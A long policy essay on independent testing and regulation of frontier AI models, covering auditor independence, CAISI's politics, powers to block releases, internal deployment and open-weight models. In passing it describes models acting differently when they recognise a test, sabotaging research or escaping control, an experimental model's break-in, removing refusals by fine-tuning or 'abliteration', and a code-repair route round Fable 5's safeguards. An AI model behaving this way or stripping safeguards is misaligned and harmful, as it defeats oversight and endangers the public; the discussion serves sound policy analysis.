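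Paying for accuracy could do harm. In Gujarat, auditors earned more when their results matched a second team's back-check. An AI evaluator paid this way would lose money by finding a dangerous ability that the second team had missed. It would be better to pay evaluators a flat fee and have the second team check narrower things, such as whether they ran the tests they reported and counted the results correctly. That would catch made-up results, but an evaluator could still be lenient by choosing easy tests.

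Random assignment is also harder in AI because there are fewer testers to choose from. In the second year of the Gujarat experiment, 34 audit firms were at work, but only a handful of evaluators can test frontier models in depth, and they have different specialities. A lottery could assign a biology risk to a group that specialises in deception and is poorly suited to judge it. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complex fields where an auditor has to learn a client's books. This would suit AI too, because evaluators need time to learn a developer's systems.

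They caution that their results may not apply to other industries. Their finding that auditors respond to who hires and pays them should carry over best, because it doesn't depend on what the auditors measure. If anything, vague standards make the problem worse, because they let an AI evaluator be lenient without writing anything false, while a lenient auditor in Gujarat had to record a false number.

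### The proposed remedies

Anthropic's framework includes several of the Gujarat remedies. A government agency could rate evaluators, for example on the rigour of their published reasoning, and assign highly rated ones to developers at random when the stakes are high. The government or a common industry fund could pay the evaluators. They would have to certify their independence, which might mean disclosing income, shares, board seats and past employment, and they might have to observe a cooling-off period before taking another job. Except for confidential information, they would generally be free to publish what they liked, including complaints about how the developer had treated them.

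Most of these remedies are optional in the framework. The evaluator it requires must have no financial interest in the developer and no major conflicts of interest, but the developer could still choose the evaluator. The framework also has no back-checks. Rating evaluators on their reasoning is useful, but a well-argued report can rest on a weak test. One partial substitute is a power for the agency to reject an evaluation if the evaluator was not disinterested or had too little time or access. A developer would then gain less from hiring a compliant evaluator and giving it only three days.

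The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further in separating developers from their auditors. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect fees from the industry and assign auditors to developers. This comes closest to the Gujarat reform, because developers would neither choose their auditors nor pay them directly.

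Its weak point is that the fees are "opt-in". The companies most likely to join are those that expect to do well, while a developer with something to hide could stay out and hire its own auditor. Something similar may have happened in Gujarat, where about 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year and the researchers suspected the worst polluters were among them. Congress could fix this by making membership compulsory for developers above a certain size.

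| | Gujarat's new rules | Anthropic's framework | Proposed clearinghouse | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, at random | The developer, with random assignment possible in high-stakes cases | The clearinghouse | The company |
| Who pays the auditor | A central pool | Undecided, but a common fund or the government could pay | A fund, from fees that companies opt to pay | The company |
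| Who checks the auditor | Engineering colleges | A government agency, perhaps through ratings | The clearinghouse | Nobody specified |

#### New York City's hiring audits

An auditor's independence doesn't help much if the law requires the auditor to check the wrong things. In 2021 New York City passed a law that requires employers to commission independent audits of AI hiring tools. It covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, so an employer can decide that its own software merely advises recruiters and needs no audit. The audit compares how the tool treats applicants of different sexes and races, but it doesn't have to examine whether the tool disadvantages older or disabled people, or whether it picks good candidates.

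The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) finds that the law appears to have been too narrow to meaningfully change employers' behaviour. It warns that a badly designed system for assessing AI could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. Frontier audits that cover only catastrophes could fail in the same way, since a developer could pass them all while its product helped fraudsters on a large scale.

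### The auditors under the White House accord

The six companies that signed the White House accord have until 31 December to hire outside auditors. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI controls, points out in Fortune (*Schellman CEO*, 2026) that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both meet the commitment with audits of very different quality. A company could, for instance, hire the firm that helped design its safeguards, or limit the audit to the safeguards it considers strongest.

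Because the companies will write their own minimum standards, a lax developer could give its auditor almost nothing to check and get a cleaner report than a strict developer would. The White House has said little about what the controls should cover. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House's December statement describes controls that monitor models' alignment in "critical areas" and keep them from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor could examine such controls thoroughly without checking whether the model can help someone make a virus, although the accord mentions biological risks.

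The reports go to a committee of independent members of the company's own board. Directors are a useful audience because they have a legal duty to look after the company and can demand changes that an outsider cannot. But the accord does not require the company to show the report to the government, its customers or the public. If an auditor found a serious problem and the board accepted it, people outside the company might never know. The companies could do better voluntarily by publishing the auditor's name, instructions and fee, and a summary that the auditor had approved.

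Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, published methods and independent reviews of auditors' work. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, as the article discloses, and strict qualifications would tend to favour established firms like hers over new ones. That is a reason to be careful about her remedies, especially accreditation, but anyone can check her description of the gap against the accord's text. She also accepts that firms like hers lack some of the necessary skills, because experts in company controls may know little about how models behave.

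### Political pressure on CAISI

Governments can fall short of the same standard. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, became director of CAISI. Tom's Hardware reported that the administration pushed him out after four days. White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company and moved across the country to take the job.

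The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons, and a federal judge later called the labelling "Orwellian". Burns's past employment was a real conflict of interest, the kind that cooling-off periods are meant to address. But selling his shares and staying out of decisions about Anthropic's models would have dealt with most of it. Removing him altogether showed CAISI's staff that good relations with the White House mattered more than these precautions.

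His successor, Chris Fall, soon took part in talks with senior Anthropic executives about restoring access to the models that his own department had restricted in June, according to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*, which cites Politico. A company may volunteer less for testing if it expects the head of the testing institute to be on the other side of a later dispute over whether it can sell its models.

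Fall resigned in July after three months, and the administration did not explain why. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counts him as the third head of CAISI to leave in about a year. This turnover makes it hard for a director to resist pressure, or even to learn the job. CAISI also seems to have lost influence. That month the White House left it out of Gold Eagle, a new programme to coordinate reports of software flaws across the government, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

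None of this shows that anyone altered a test result, but outsiders would struggle to find out if someone had, because CAISI no longer publishes its evaluations and its staff now report informally to the White House, according to ABC News. NDTV notes that even CAISI's published assessments of Chinese models revealed little about its methods. A government that publishes the faults of foreign models but keeps those of American models private invites suspicion that it is protecting its own industry, even if it has good reasons for confidentiality.

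#### Influence from the companies

Pressure can also come from the industry. In February 2025 the US institute chose Scale AI as the first outside company authorised to evaluate models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale, which mainly supplied training data for AI, was to write the test criteria with the institute. Developers could decide whether to share their test results with the government. The arrangement would have allowed more companies to get their models tested, but it gave a supplier to the industry a say in how the government would judge the industry's products. Four months later, Meta bought almost half of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang.

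OpenAI's plan for CAISI to develop measurements with the developers carries a similar risk. Khan argues that a body which keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from whichever party has the most technical skill. She would still let the government change the standards, but through the usual process for binding rules, in which an agency publishes a proposed change, invites comments and gives reasons for its decision. This would be slow in a fast-moving field, but it would give universities and smaller companies a chance to object before a developer's preferred test became official.

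The movement of staff between testing bodies and industry is harder to deal with. Khan wants testers to wait before they return to industry. A longer wait gives them less to gain by pleasing a future employer, but fewer experts will take the job. A short wait that applies only to companies they have tested may be enough.

### Protecting a government tester

The usual way to shield a public body from politicians is to give its head a fixed term and allow dismissal only for serious misconduct. American law now makes that harder. The Federation of American Scientists argues that two Supreme Court decisions limit the expertise and independence that federal agencies can bring to testing. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies on unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. The federation therefore wants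 private auditors to do the testing under government oversight. But a federal clearinghouse would accredit and assign the auditors, so a president who wanted to influence the results could put pressure on the clearinghouse.

Anthropic would instead restrict what the agency can do. The agency would have to hold models of equal ability to the same standards, and could not favour or punish a developer for reasons unrelated to the evaluation or the risks. Developers could challenge its decisions in court under a fast procedure. These rules would help a company in Anthropic's position, and Anthropic clearly has its own experience in mind. They would do much less to prevent favouritism, because a company that gets an easy test has no reason to sue.

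A duty to publish would help with both problems. If CAISI had to publish its methods, a list of the models it had tested and a summary of every result by a fixed date, officials could not quietly withhold a bad report on a favoured company or single out a disfavoured one. Some details of biology and cyber tests would have to stay secret, but an inspector with a security clearance could check them and tell Congress whether the public summary was fair.

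Using several testers would make pressure on any one of them less effective. The White House can stop CAISI from publishing, but it has no such authority over UK AISI, which reports to British ministers with different interests. However, if the developer can choose among the reports, more testers will only give it more chances to get a favorable one. To prevent this, the developer would have to give each tester comparable access and publish all their findings.

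Having several testers would also make back-checks possible, which AI testing currently lacks. CAISI and UK AISI already have an agreement to share research and tests, and each could repeat a random fifth of the other's unclassified evaluations with the same model version, tools and token budget. Both would have to explain any difference in their results, though a difference would not prove that either had given in to pressure.

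## Whether a failed test should stop a release

Even when a tester is competent and independent, a developer can still ignore its findings. In June 2026 the two leading American developers proposed different responses to this problem, OpenAI in a blueprint published on 2 June and Anthropic in a framework published on 10 June.

| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner | CAISI | An independent evaluator, whose reports a government agency reviews |
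| Timing | Before public release | At regular intervals, with no duty to finish before a release |
| After a bad result | The developer publishes the findings and its response, then decides for itself | The agency can seek fines, a ban on new releases or limits on models already in use |
| Limits on the government | CAISI can only recommend changes | Options include court enforcement, a closed list of grounds and equal treatment of developers |
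| If the examiner has too little time | The developer may release without penalty | The agency may treat the evaluation as invalid |

Khan describes OpenAI's version as, in practice, a well-funded government red team with a disclosure requirement. That could still achieve a good deal. A developer that released a model against CAISI's published advice would have to explain itself to customers and investors, and a court could later treat the warning as proof that the company knew of the danger. Advice also suits current testing, whose results are often hard to interpret. Testers who can only advise may get more cooperation too, because developers have less reason to fight their findings. Khan accepts that preventing a single government censor from blocking a company's release is a legitimate aim.

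Anthropic set out a range of options instead of one design. Under the main one, Anthropic would let the agency act on four grounds:

1. The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards on.

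This list is attractive because an agency could establish the first three items from records, without estimating how dangerous a model is. The penalties are also graded, and restricting a model that people already use would be reserved for "extreme cases."

Under Anthropic's framework, however, the agency might act too late. The evaluator reviews a risk report that appears every six months, and the agency works from documents that the developer publishes when it releases a model or later, so a dangerous model could be on sale before the agency had any grounds to act. OpenAI's plan would produce a warning in time but would not give anyone the power to act on it. A law could combine OpenAI's earlier warning with the power that Anthropic proposes.

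### Harm that nobody can undo

The main argument for a power to block releases is that disclosure and liability work too slowly in the worst cases. As Khan points out, a lawsuit after a biological attack does not undo it, and publishing testers' warnings about a model does not prevent its release.

Liability also deters a company only up to the amount it can lose. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is considering a release with a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. If the release would earn it $20 billion, it comes out ahead on average, even though the expected harm exceeds the gain. Publishing the risk would make the release unprofitable only if enough customers left.

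Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei's view in November that liability alone cannot ensure safety, but that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued. The second point is sensible, because a company with immunity would have less reason to fix dangers that the official test missed.

The argument for blocking a release depends on the harm being irreversible, so it supports a power to block releases that pose a few extreme dangers, but gives little support to a general licensing requirement for AI.

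### False alarms and political abuse

The US government has already blocked models without a law written for the purpose. In May 2026 the White House vetoed wider access to Mythos, according to Mowshowitz, in *AI #167*. Its export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lasted from 12 to 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

The June case looks like a false alarm, at least in Mowshowitz's account in *AI #173*. Amazon had told officials about a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The model refused requests to hack a server, but a user who asked it to fix some code could learn from the repair where the weakness was. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 easily found the same weaknesses, and both stayed on the market. Officials wanted Anthropic to fix the problem first, but Mowshowitz thought this was impossible because a model that can secure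 code must be able to find flaws in it.

Officials may have had better reasons than the ones he reports. But the administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic, and outsiders couldn't tell which motive mattered more. Opponents of blocking releases can fairly cite this as a warning about how governments use that power. It is a weaker argument against passing a law, because the government used the power without one.

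An honest agency would also block some harmless models, and the speed of appeals can matter as much as the accuracy of the test. Suppose that developers submit 30 models a year, that two are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly fails 5% of the rest. On average, the agency blocks 1.8 dangerous models and 1.4 harmless ones a year. If each dangerous release would do $10 billion of expected harm, the agency prevents $18 billion of harm. If a wrongful block lasts three weeks and costs $1 billion, wrongful blocks cost $1.4 billion a year, far less than the harm prevented. If slow appeals raise the cost of each wrongful block to $15 billion, the total is $21 billion, and the power to block releases does more harm than good.

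#### Anthropic's safeguards

Court enforcement would require the agency to sue instead of issuing its own orders, so an official with a grudge would have to persuade a judge. Since a lawsuit could take too long in an emergency, the framework suggests temporary orders that lapse after a set period unless a court upholds them. This is probably the best of its options, because the government could act immediately but would soon have to justify the order in court.

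Under limited discretion, the agency could act only on the four listed grounds, not on its own estimate of the risk. This would make a pretext harder to invent, but it would also keep the government from acting on its main advantage, which is secret knowledge. If intelligence officials knew that a model's instructions for a weapon would work, but the developer and the evaluator both thought they would not, the agency would have no grounds to act. Congress could solve this by letting the government's own classified test count as an evaluation.

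Equal treatment would have forced officials in June to explain why they had stopped Fable 5 and left GPT-5.5 alone.

Anthropic's October draft bill used these ideas to make blocking a model very difficult. Only a judge could halt one. According to CNA, an evaluator who found an "imminent" risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. The bill covered foreseeable risks of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) mocked the idea that $999 million of damage would be acceptable. But any threshold excludes damage just below it, and California law uses similar figures.

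The word "imminent" is a more serious obstacle. A test can show that a model would help someone make a virus, but not that anyone is about to try. A judge could accept the test result and still find no imminent harm. The June framework required only a "significant" risk, so the draft was a retreat from Anthropic's own proposal.

Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. Charlie Bullock also preferred the FRONTIER Act, but called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had offered. Anthropic soon promised to revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

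### When the agency runs out of time

A law that requires a test before release also has to specify what happens if the testers are late. Suppose that five developers each submit six models a year and that an evaluation takes one team three weeks. One team working year-round could complete about 17 of the 30 evaluations. Under OpenAI's rule, the developers could release the other 13 models untested. Two teams could complete about 34 evaluations, which looks like enough.

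It is not enough when releases bunch together, as they tend to when companies are racing each other. Suppose that all five developers submit a model on the same day and that the law allows 30 days. The two teams finish two evaluations on day 21, two more on day 42 and the last on day 63. The result then depends on the default:

| If the deadline passes | Two teams, five models on one day | One team, 30 models over a year |
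|---|---|---|
| The developer may release | 2 tested, 3 released untested | About 17 tested, 13 released untested |
| The testers get one 30-day extension | 4 tested, 1 released untested | Still about 17 tested |
| The developer must wait | All 5 tested, the last after 63 days | About 17 tested, with 13 waiting at the end of the year |

An extension deals with most of the bunching but not with a permanent shortage of testers, because the team still completes only 17 evaluations a year. Making developers wait ensures that every released model has been tested, but with one team it would limit the whole industry to 17 releases a year, and the backlog after the first year would take another 39 weeks to clear.

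OpenAI wants the automatic release so that slow testing does not discourage companies from improving their models in small steps. Khan objects that "the regime binds least when capacity is thinnest", and would match CAISI's funding to the number of evaluations. The rule also gives developers a reason to submit at a busy time or answer the testers' questions slowly. Pausing the deadline while testers wait for information would remove the reason to answer slowly. It would be harder to stop a government hostile to testing from ending it by cutting CAISI's budget.

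If developers must wait for a test result before releasing a model, a government that disliked a company could delay the release by doing nothing, and the company would have no finding to challenge in court.

American drug law sets different defaults for trials and sales. A company may start its first trial in people 30 days after applying, unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, but it may not sell the drug without the agency's approval, even if the decision is late. An AI law could work similarly. After 30 days without an answer, the developer could offer its model to a small group of vetted customers, but not to the public. In the example, the last of the five models would reach those customers on day 30 and everyone else on day 63. The developer would still lose something, but much less than under a complete halt.

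### What aviation can teach

In June, Amodei proposed a regime like the FAA's, with the power to block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, separately approves an aircraft's design, the factory that builds it and each aircraft that leaves the factory. The manufacturer does most of the analysis and flight testing, and some of the checking. After approval, the FAA can still order repairs or ground every aircraft of that type.

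A regulator that relies on a test before release will sometimes be wrong, so it also needs the power to withdraw its approval and the willingness to do so. Boeing's 737 MAX passed certification even though its flight-control software could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The FAA then grounded the aircraft in the United States for about 20 months, after many other countries had already grounded it.

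The comparison with aircraft certification fails in several places. Under FAA guidance for airliners, a failure that would cause a crash should have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can estimate that probability from the measured failure rates of parts and from long experience with similar designs. AI testers have no comparable figure for the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe, and no agreed way to calculate one. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, a problem that aircraft inspectors do not face.

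The FAA also requires a manufacturer to prove that its design meets the standards. Under Anthropic's framework, the agency would instead have to show that the developer had committed one of the listed violations. That is more lenient than the FAA's rule, perhaps rightly, since nobody can yet prove that a frontier model is safe. If Congress required such proof today, it would in effect ban new models.

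Sacks objects that FAA and FDA approvals take years, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). A review of several years is tolerable for an airliner that will fly for decades, but it would make no sense for a model that its developer expects to replace within months. The FAA is a better example of the powers an AI agency might need than of how quickly it should act.

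Amodei does not expect the comparison with aeroplanes to last. He thinks the most powerful systems may soon look more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon, and that stricter rules may then be necessary.

### Models in use before release

A developer can use a new model internally long before releasing it, whereas an airliner can't carry paying passengers until it is certified. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025, as AI takes on more of the work of building AI. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. A test just before the June release could therefore have come about four months after Anthropic first had the model.

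A test at release comes early enough to stop customers from misusing a model, because they do not have it yet, but too late for dangers that begin inside the company. Before release, a spy could steal the model, or the model could attack other computers during an experiment, sabotage research it was helping with, or speed up the building of a more dangerous successor. A rule that covered only public releases could make these dangers worse by giving developers a reason to use their strongest models privately for longer.

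Anthropic's June framework dealt with internal models mainly through its risk reports, which would cover any internal model substantially riskier than the public ones. But a model can do a lot of work in the six months between reports. In September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators examine training methods as well as finished models, which would let them notice problems earlier.

Testing a model before internal use is straightforward in principle, since testers can run it. Before training, an examiner could only check the developer's security, the behaviour of its previous model and the developer's forecast of what the new model will be able to do. Such forecasts are often wrong, so a favourable review before training should not replace a test afterwards.

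#### Amodei's November plan

Under the plan Amodei published on 30 November, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or started using one internally. The government could block training, internal use or public release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. According to Stanton, these decisions would follow a "well-defined administrative process". Amodei wants this process to prevent arbitrary or secret judgements. The plan drops the October draft's requirement that the danger be imminent. An administrative process might also let an agency act before going to court.

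La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* ("Dario Amodei of Anthropic again proposes slowing the pace") reports that another of Amodei's principles would let regulators stop developers from training or releasing models above certain levels of ability unless their safeguards were equally strong. This would turn the kind of promise developers make in their own safety policies into a legal duty.

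Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much stronger model to improve later ones. The delay would give researchers time to test the model and improve security, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait for its own models and exempts safety work.

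The effect depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose that building the next model takes 180 days with the old model's help and 120 days with the new one's. If developers must use the old model for the first w days, they lose

w × (1 − 120/180) = w/3 days.

A 14-day wait therefore adds about five days, and a 90-day wait adds 30. If the new model could do the job in 30 days, the 90-day wait would add 75 days, for a total of 105. The rule slows development most when AI is speeding it up most, which is the effect it should have.

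A 90-day wait would still allow rapid progress. A model could help build its successor, which could help build the next one, about four times a year. With a 60-day wait, this could happen about six times a year.

#### Replies to the plan

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that works on AI safety, thought the waiting periods were too short. He said nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The arithmetic partly supports his view, although the government could use its separate power to block a release if the testers found something alarming during the wait.

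Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build such AI first, its benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. Hours after his essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Such limits would have little effect unless someone could stop a developer from exceeding them, so they would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's June blueprint.

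Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, doubt that anyone can judge models case by case. Scientists do not know how to reliably predict a model's dangers, so developers might continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval". A power to block releases adds to this problem, because people may assume that any model the government has not blocked is safe. An agency could reduce that risk by publishing what its tests did not cover. But if the tests are as poor as Westover and Sheffield fear, only a limit on development itself would help.

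Other critics ask who would enforce the plan. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's 14-day wait, and that the company itself decides which work counts as safety research. Evaluators inside the company could check both if they could see its computing records. But Mowshowitz, though he praised the commitment to embedded evaluators, reports that developers have not given them full employee access, partly to protect trade secrets. He also worries that a less willing company could easily write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little.

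Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI but not at all about controlling the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The complaint is not quite fair, since Amodei asked for a defined process, though he gave few details. The safeguards in the June framework would answer much of the complaint if Congress added them.

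In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Saif Khan (of the Institute for Progress) and colleagues suggest a milder response than blocking a release. The government would define in advance when automated research becomes severely risky. If a company's research reached that point, the government would give it incentives to move people and computers from the riskiest research into safety work or into spreading the benefits of existing models. This would cost less than a halt and leave less room for political abuse, but it would be too weak a response to a model that was already out of control.

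Bullock agreed with much of Amodei's essay but doubted that Anthropic would act on it, because the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was the October draft. He proposed that someone write the strong bill the essay describes, so that Anthropic would have to say publicly whether it supported the bill.

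## Open-weight models, foreign models and other countries' rules

Most plans for testing assume that a developer can still correct or withdraw a model after releasing it. This is true of closed models, which run on servers the developer controls. But developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone can then download, run and change the model, and the developer cannot correct or withdraw those copies.

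According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), US export controls restricted foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, and Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. No order could have switched off a model that thousands of people already had on their own computers.

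### What a test can show about an open-weight model

Many of a closed model's safeguards lie outside the model, in filters, customer checks and monitoring. Someone who runs downloaded weights can leave these out. Users can also remove the refusals trained into the model, either by fine-tuning it on examples of compliance or by "abliteration", which alters the weights to suppress refusals. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), an evaluation of a Chinese model, warns that users who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however well these resist clever prompts. Ordinary red teaming of an open-weight model therefore shows only how well it resists people who don't modify it.

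Testers also need to know what a model can do after a skilled user has altered it. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its staff fine-tuned the larger one to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. They judged that even this version fell short of the level at which the company's own rules require extra safeguards. Such a test takes much more work than sending prompts to a finished model, and outsiders can run it before release only if the developer lets them fine-tune the model.

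A test result for an open-weight model also has to hold for longer. Suppose a model passes in January, and in June somebody publishes a tool that brings out a hacking ability the testers missed. If the model is closed, its developer can add a filter that week, but if it is open-weight, the developer can publish a safer version and people can still use the old one, without the developer seeing who they are or what they use it for. An open-weight model should therefore have to pass by a wider margin, to allow for abilities its users will discover after the test.

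Once the weights are public, however, outside testing becomes easier. Anyone can test the model without the developer's permission, examine its internal workings and repeat another team's work on exactly the same version. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall cites Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, who says that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get special access to closed models than those who study defence. Open weights can also help defenders. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate a break-in by an experimental OpenAI model, because commercial American models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

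### Should open and closed models face the same test?

Anthropic argued in its March 2024 post that open-weight models should undergo third-party testing. It thought that the vast majority of existing models, perhaps all of them, were safe to release openly, but that this might change as models improved. If testers found a serious misuse, the developer of a closed model could block it with filters or let only verified customers fine-tune the model. Anyone who wanted to publish the weights of an equally capable model would have to train it to resist the misuse, even after fine-tuning. Anthropic acknowledged that this would be very costly.

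Holding open and closed models to the same test could in effect ban open release, because nobody has a reliable way to make safeguards survive fine-tuning. Suppose a closed model and an open one each complete a dangerous task in 40% of attempts with their safeguards off, and a model fails the test if it completes the task more than 10% of the time when people use it. The closed model's safeguards stop 95% of attempts, so it completes the task 2% of the time (40% × 5%) and passes. Users can remove the open model's safeguards by fine-tuning, so it fails at 40%, and its developer could fix that only by making the model less capable.

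A model that completed the task in 8% of attempts would pass either way, so the ban would cover only models above the threshold. More models will exceed it as they improve, and how many the ban covers will then depend largely on how many misuses are on the forbidden list. Anthropic wanted a "narrow and serious" list.

A fixed threshold also does not account for what attackers can already get. If they can download one model that completes the task 40% of the time, blocking a second one protects almost nobody. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers would probably not keep comparable models from malicious users elsewhere. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* says it would be futile to enforce a ban on Chinese open models and advises preparing for a world in which powerful models are free and have no guardrails. These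 arguments are strong once a dangerous model is public, but they do not apply to the first such model, which is the most important one for a test to catch.

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving American developers an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. If the open models were somewhat weaker than the best closed ones, banks and hospitals could use the closed ones to repair their systems before attackers could download equally capable models.

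### The exemption from the American framework

The secret, voluntary framework that the White House presented to companies in August 2026 exempts open-weight models. Reports emphasise different parts of the exemption. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, described an exemption for open models, and Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, specified American-made ones. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that the exemption also covered Chinese models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) ("White House AI review excludes American open-weight models") added that officials might still review an open model later if its abilities improved sharply.

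The government loses little by exempting Chinese models, since their developers were unlikely to volunteer for a review. It loses more by exempting American ones, because some of their developers might have agreed, and only a review before release could have kept a dangerous model from spreading. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended the framework's flexibility by saying that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. Rapid change is a reason to let testers update their methods, but it doesn't explain why they should skip models that nobody can correct after release.

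American businesses already use many of these models. Hall reports that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in August were Chinese and open-weight. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with another House committee, found that much of the American use is hard to track and that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

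### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI can test a Chinese open-weight model without an agreement with the developer. It downloads the weights and runs them on cloud servers it controls, so the developer doesn't see the questions. Its first large study, in September 2025, compared three models from DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The study measured the models' ability, how easily an attacker could hijack or jailbreak them, what they cost, how many people downloaded them, and how often they repeated misleading claims by the Chinese Communist Party.

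The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) published in May, was about ability and cost. It used nine benchmarks in five fields, including two whose tasks were not public. To combine the results, CAISI used item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves the task is

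p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>).

CAISI converts models' abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10<sup>460/400</sup>). On a task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 61% of the time.

This put V4 Pro level with GPT-5, a model about eight months older. DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a lag of only about two months. The difference is a good argument for outside testing, because DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results.

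CAISI tested two more Chinese models in July, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after Moonshot launched the model online and four days before the deadline the company had set for publishing the weights.

| Chinese models | Ability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for American models |
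| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | About 8 months behind | Not covered |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Similar to an American model about 6 months older, or 4 months older in hacking | Refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 32% on a test of building attacks, against 76% for the leading American models | Did not stop it from attempting attacks |

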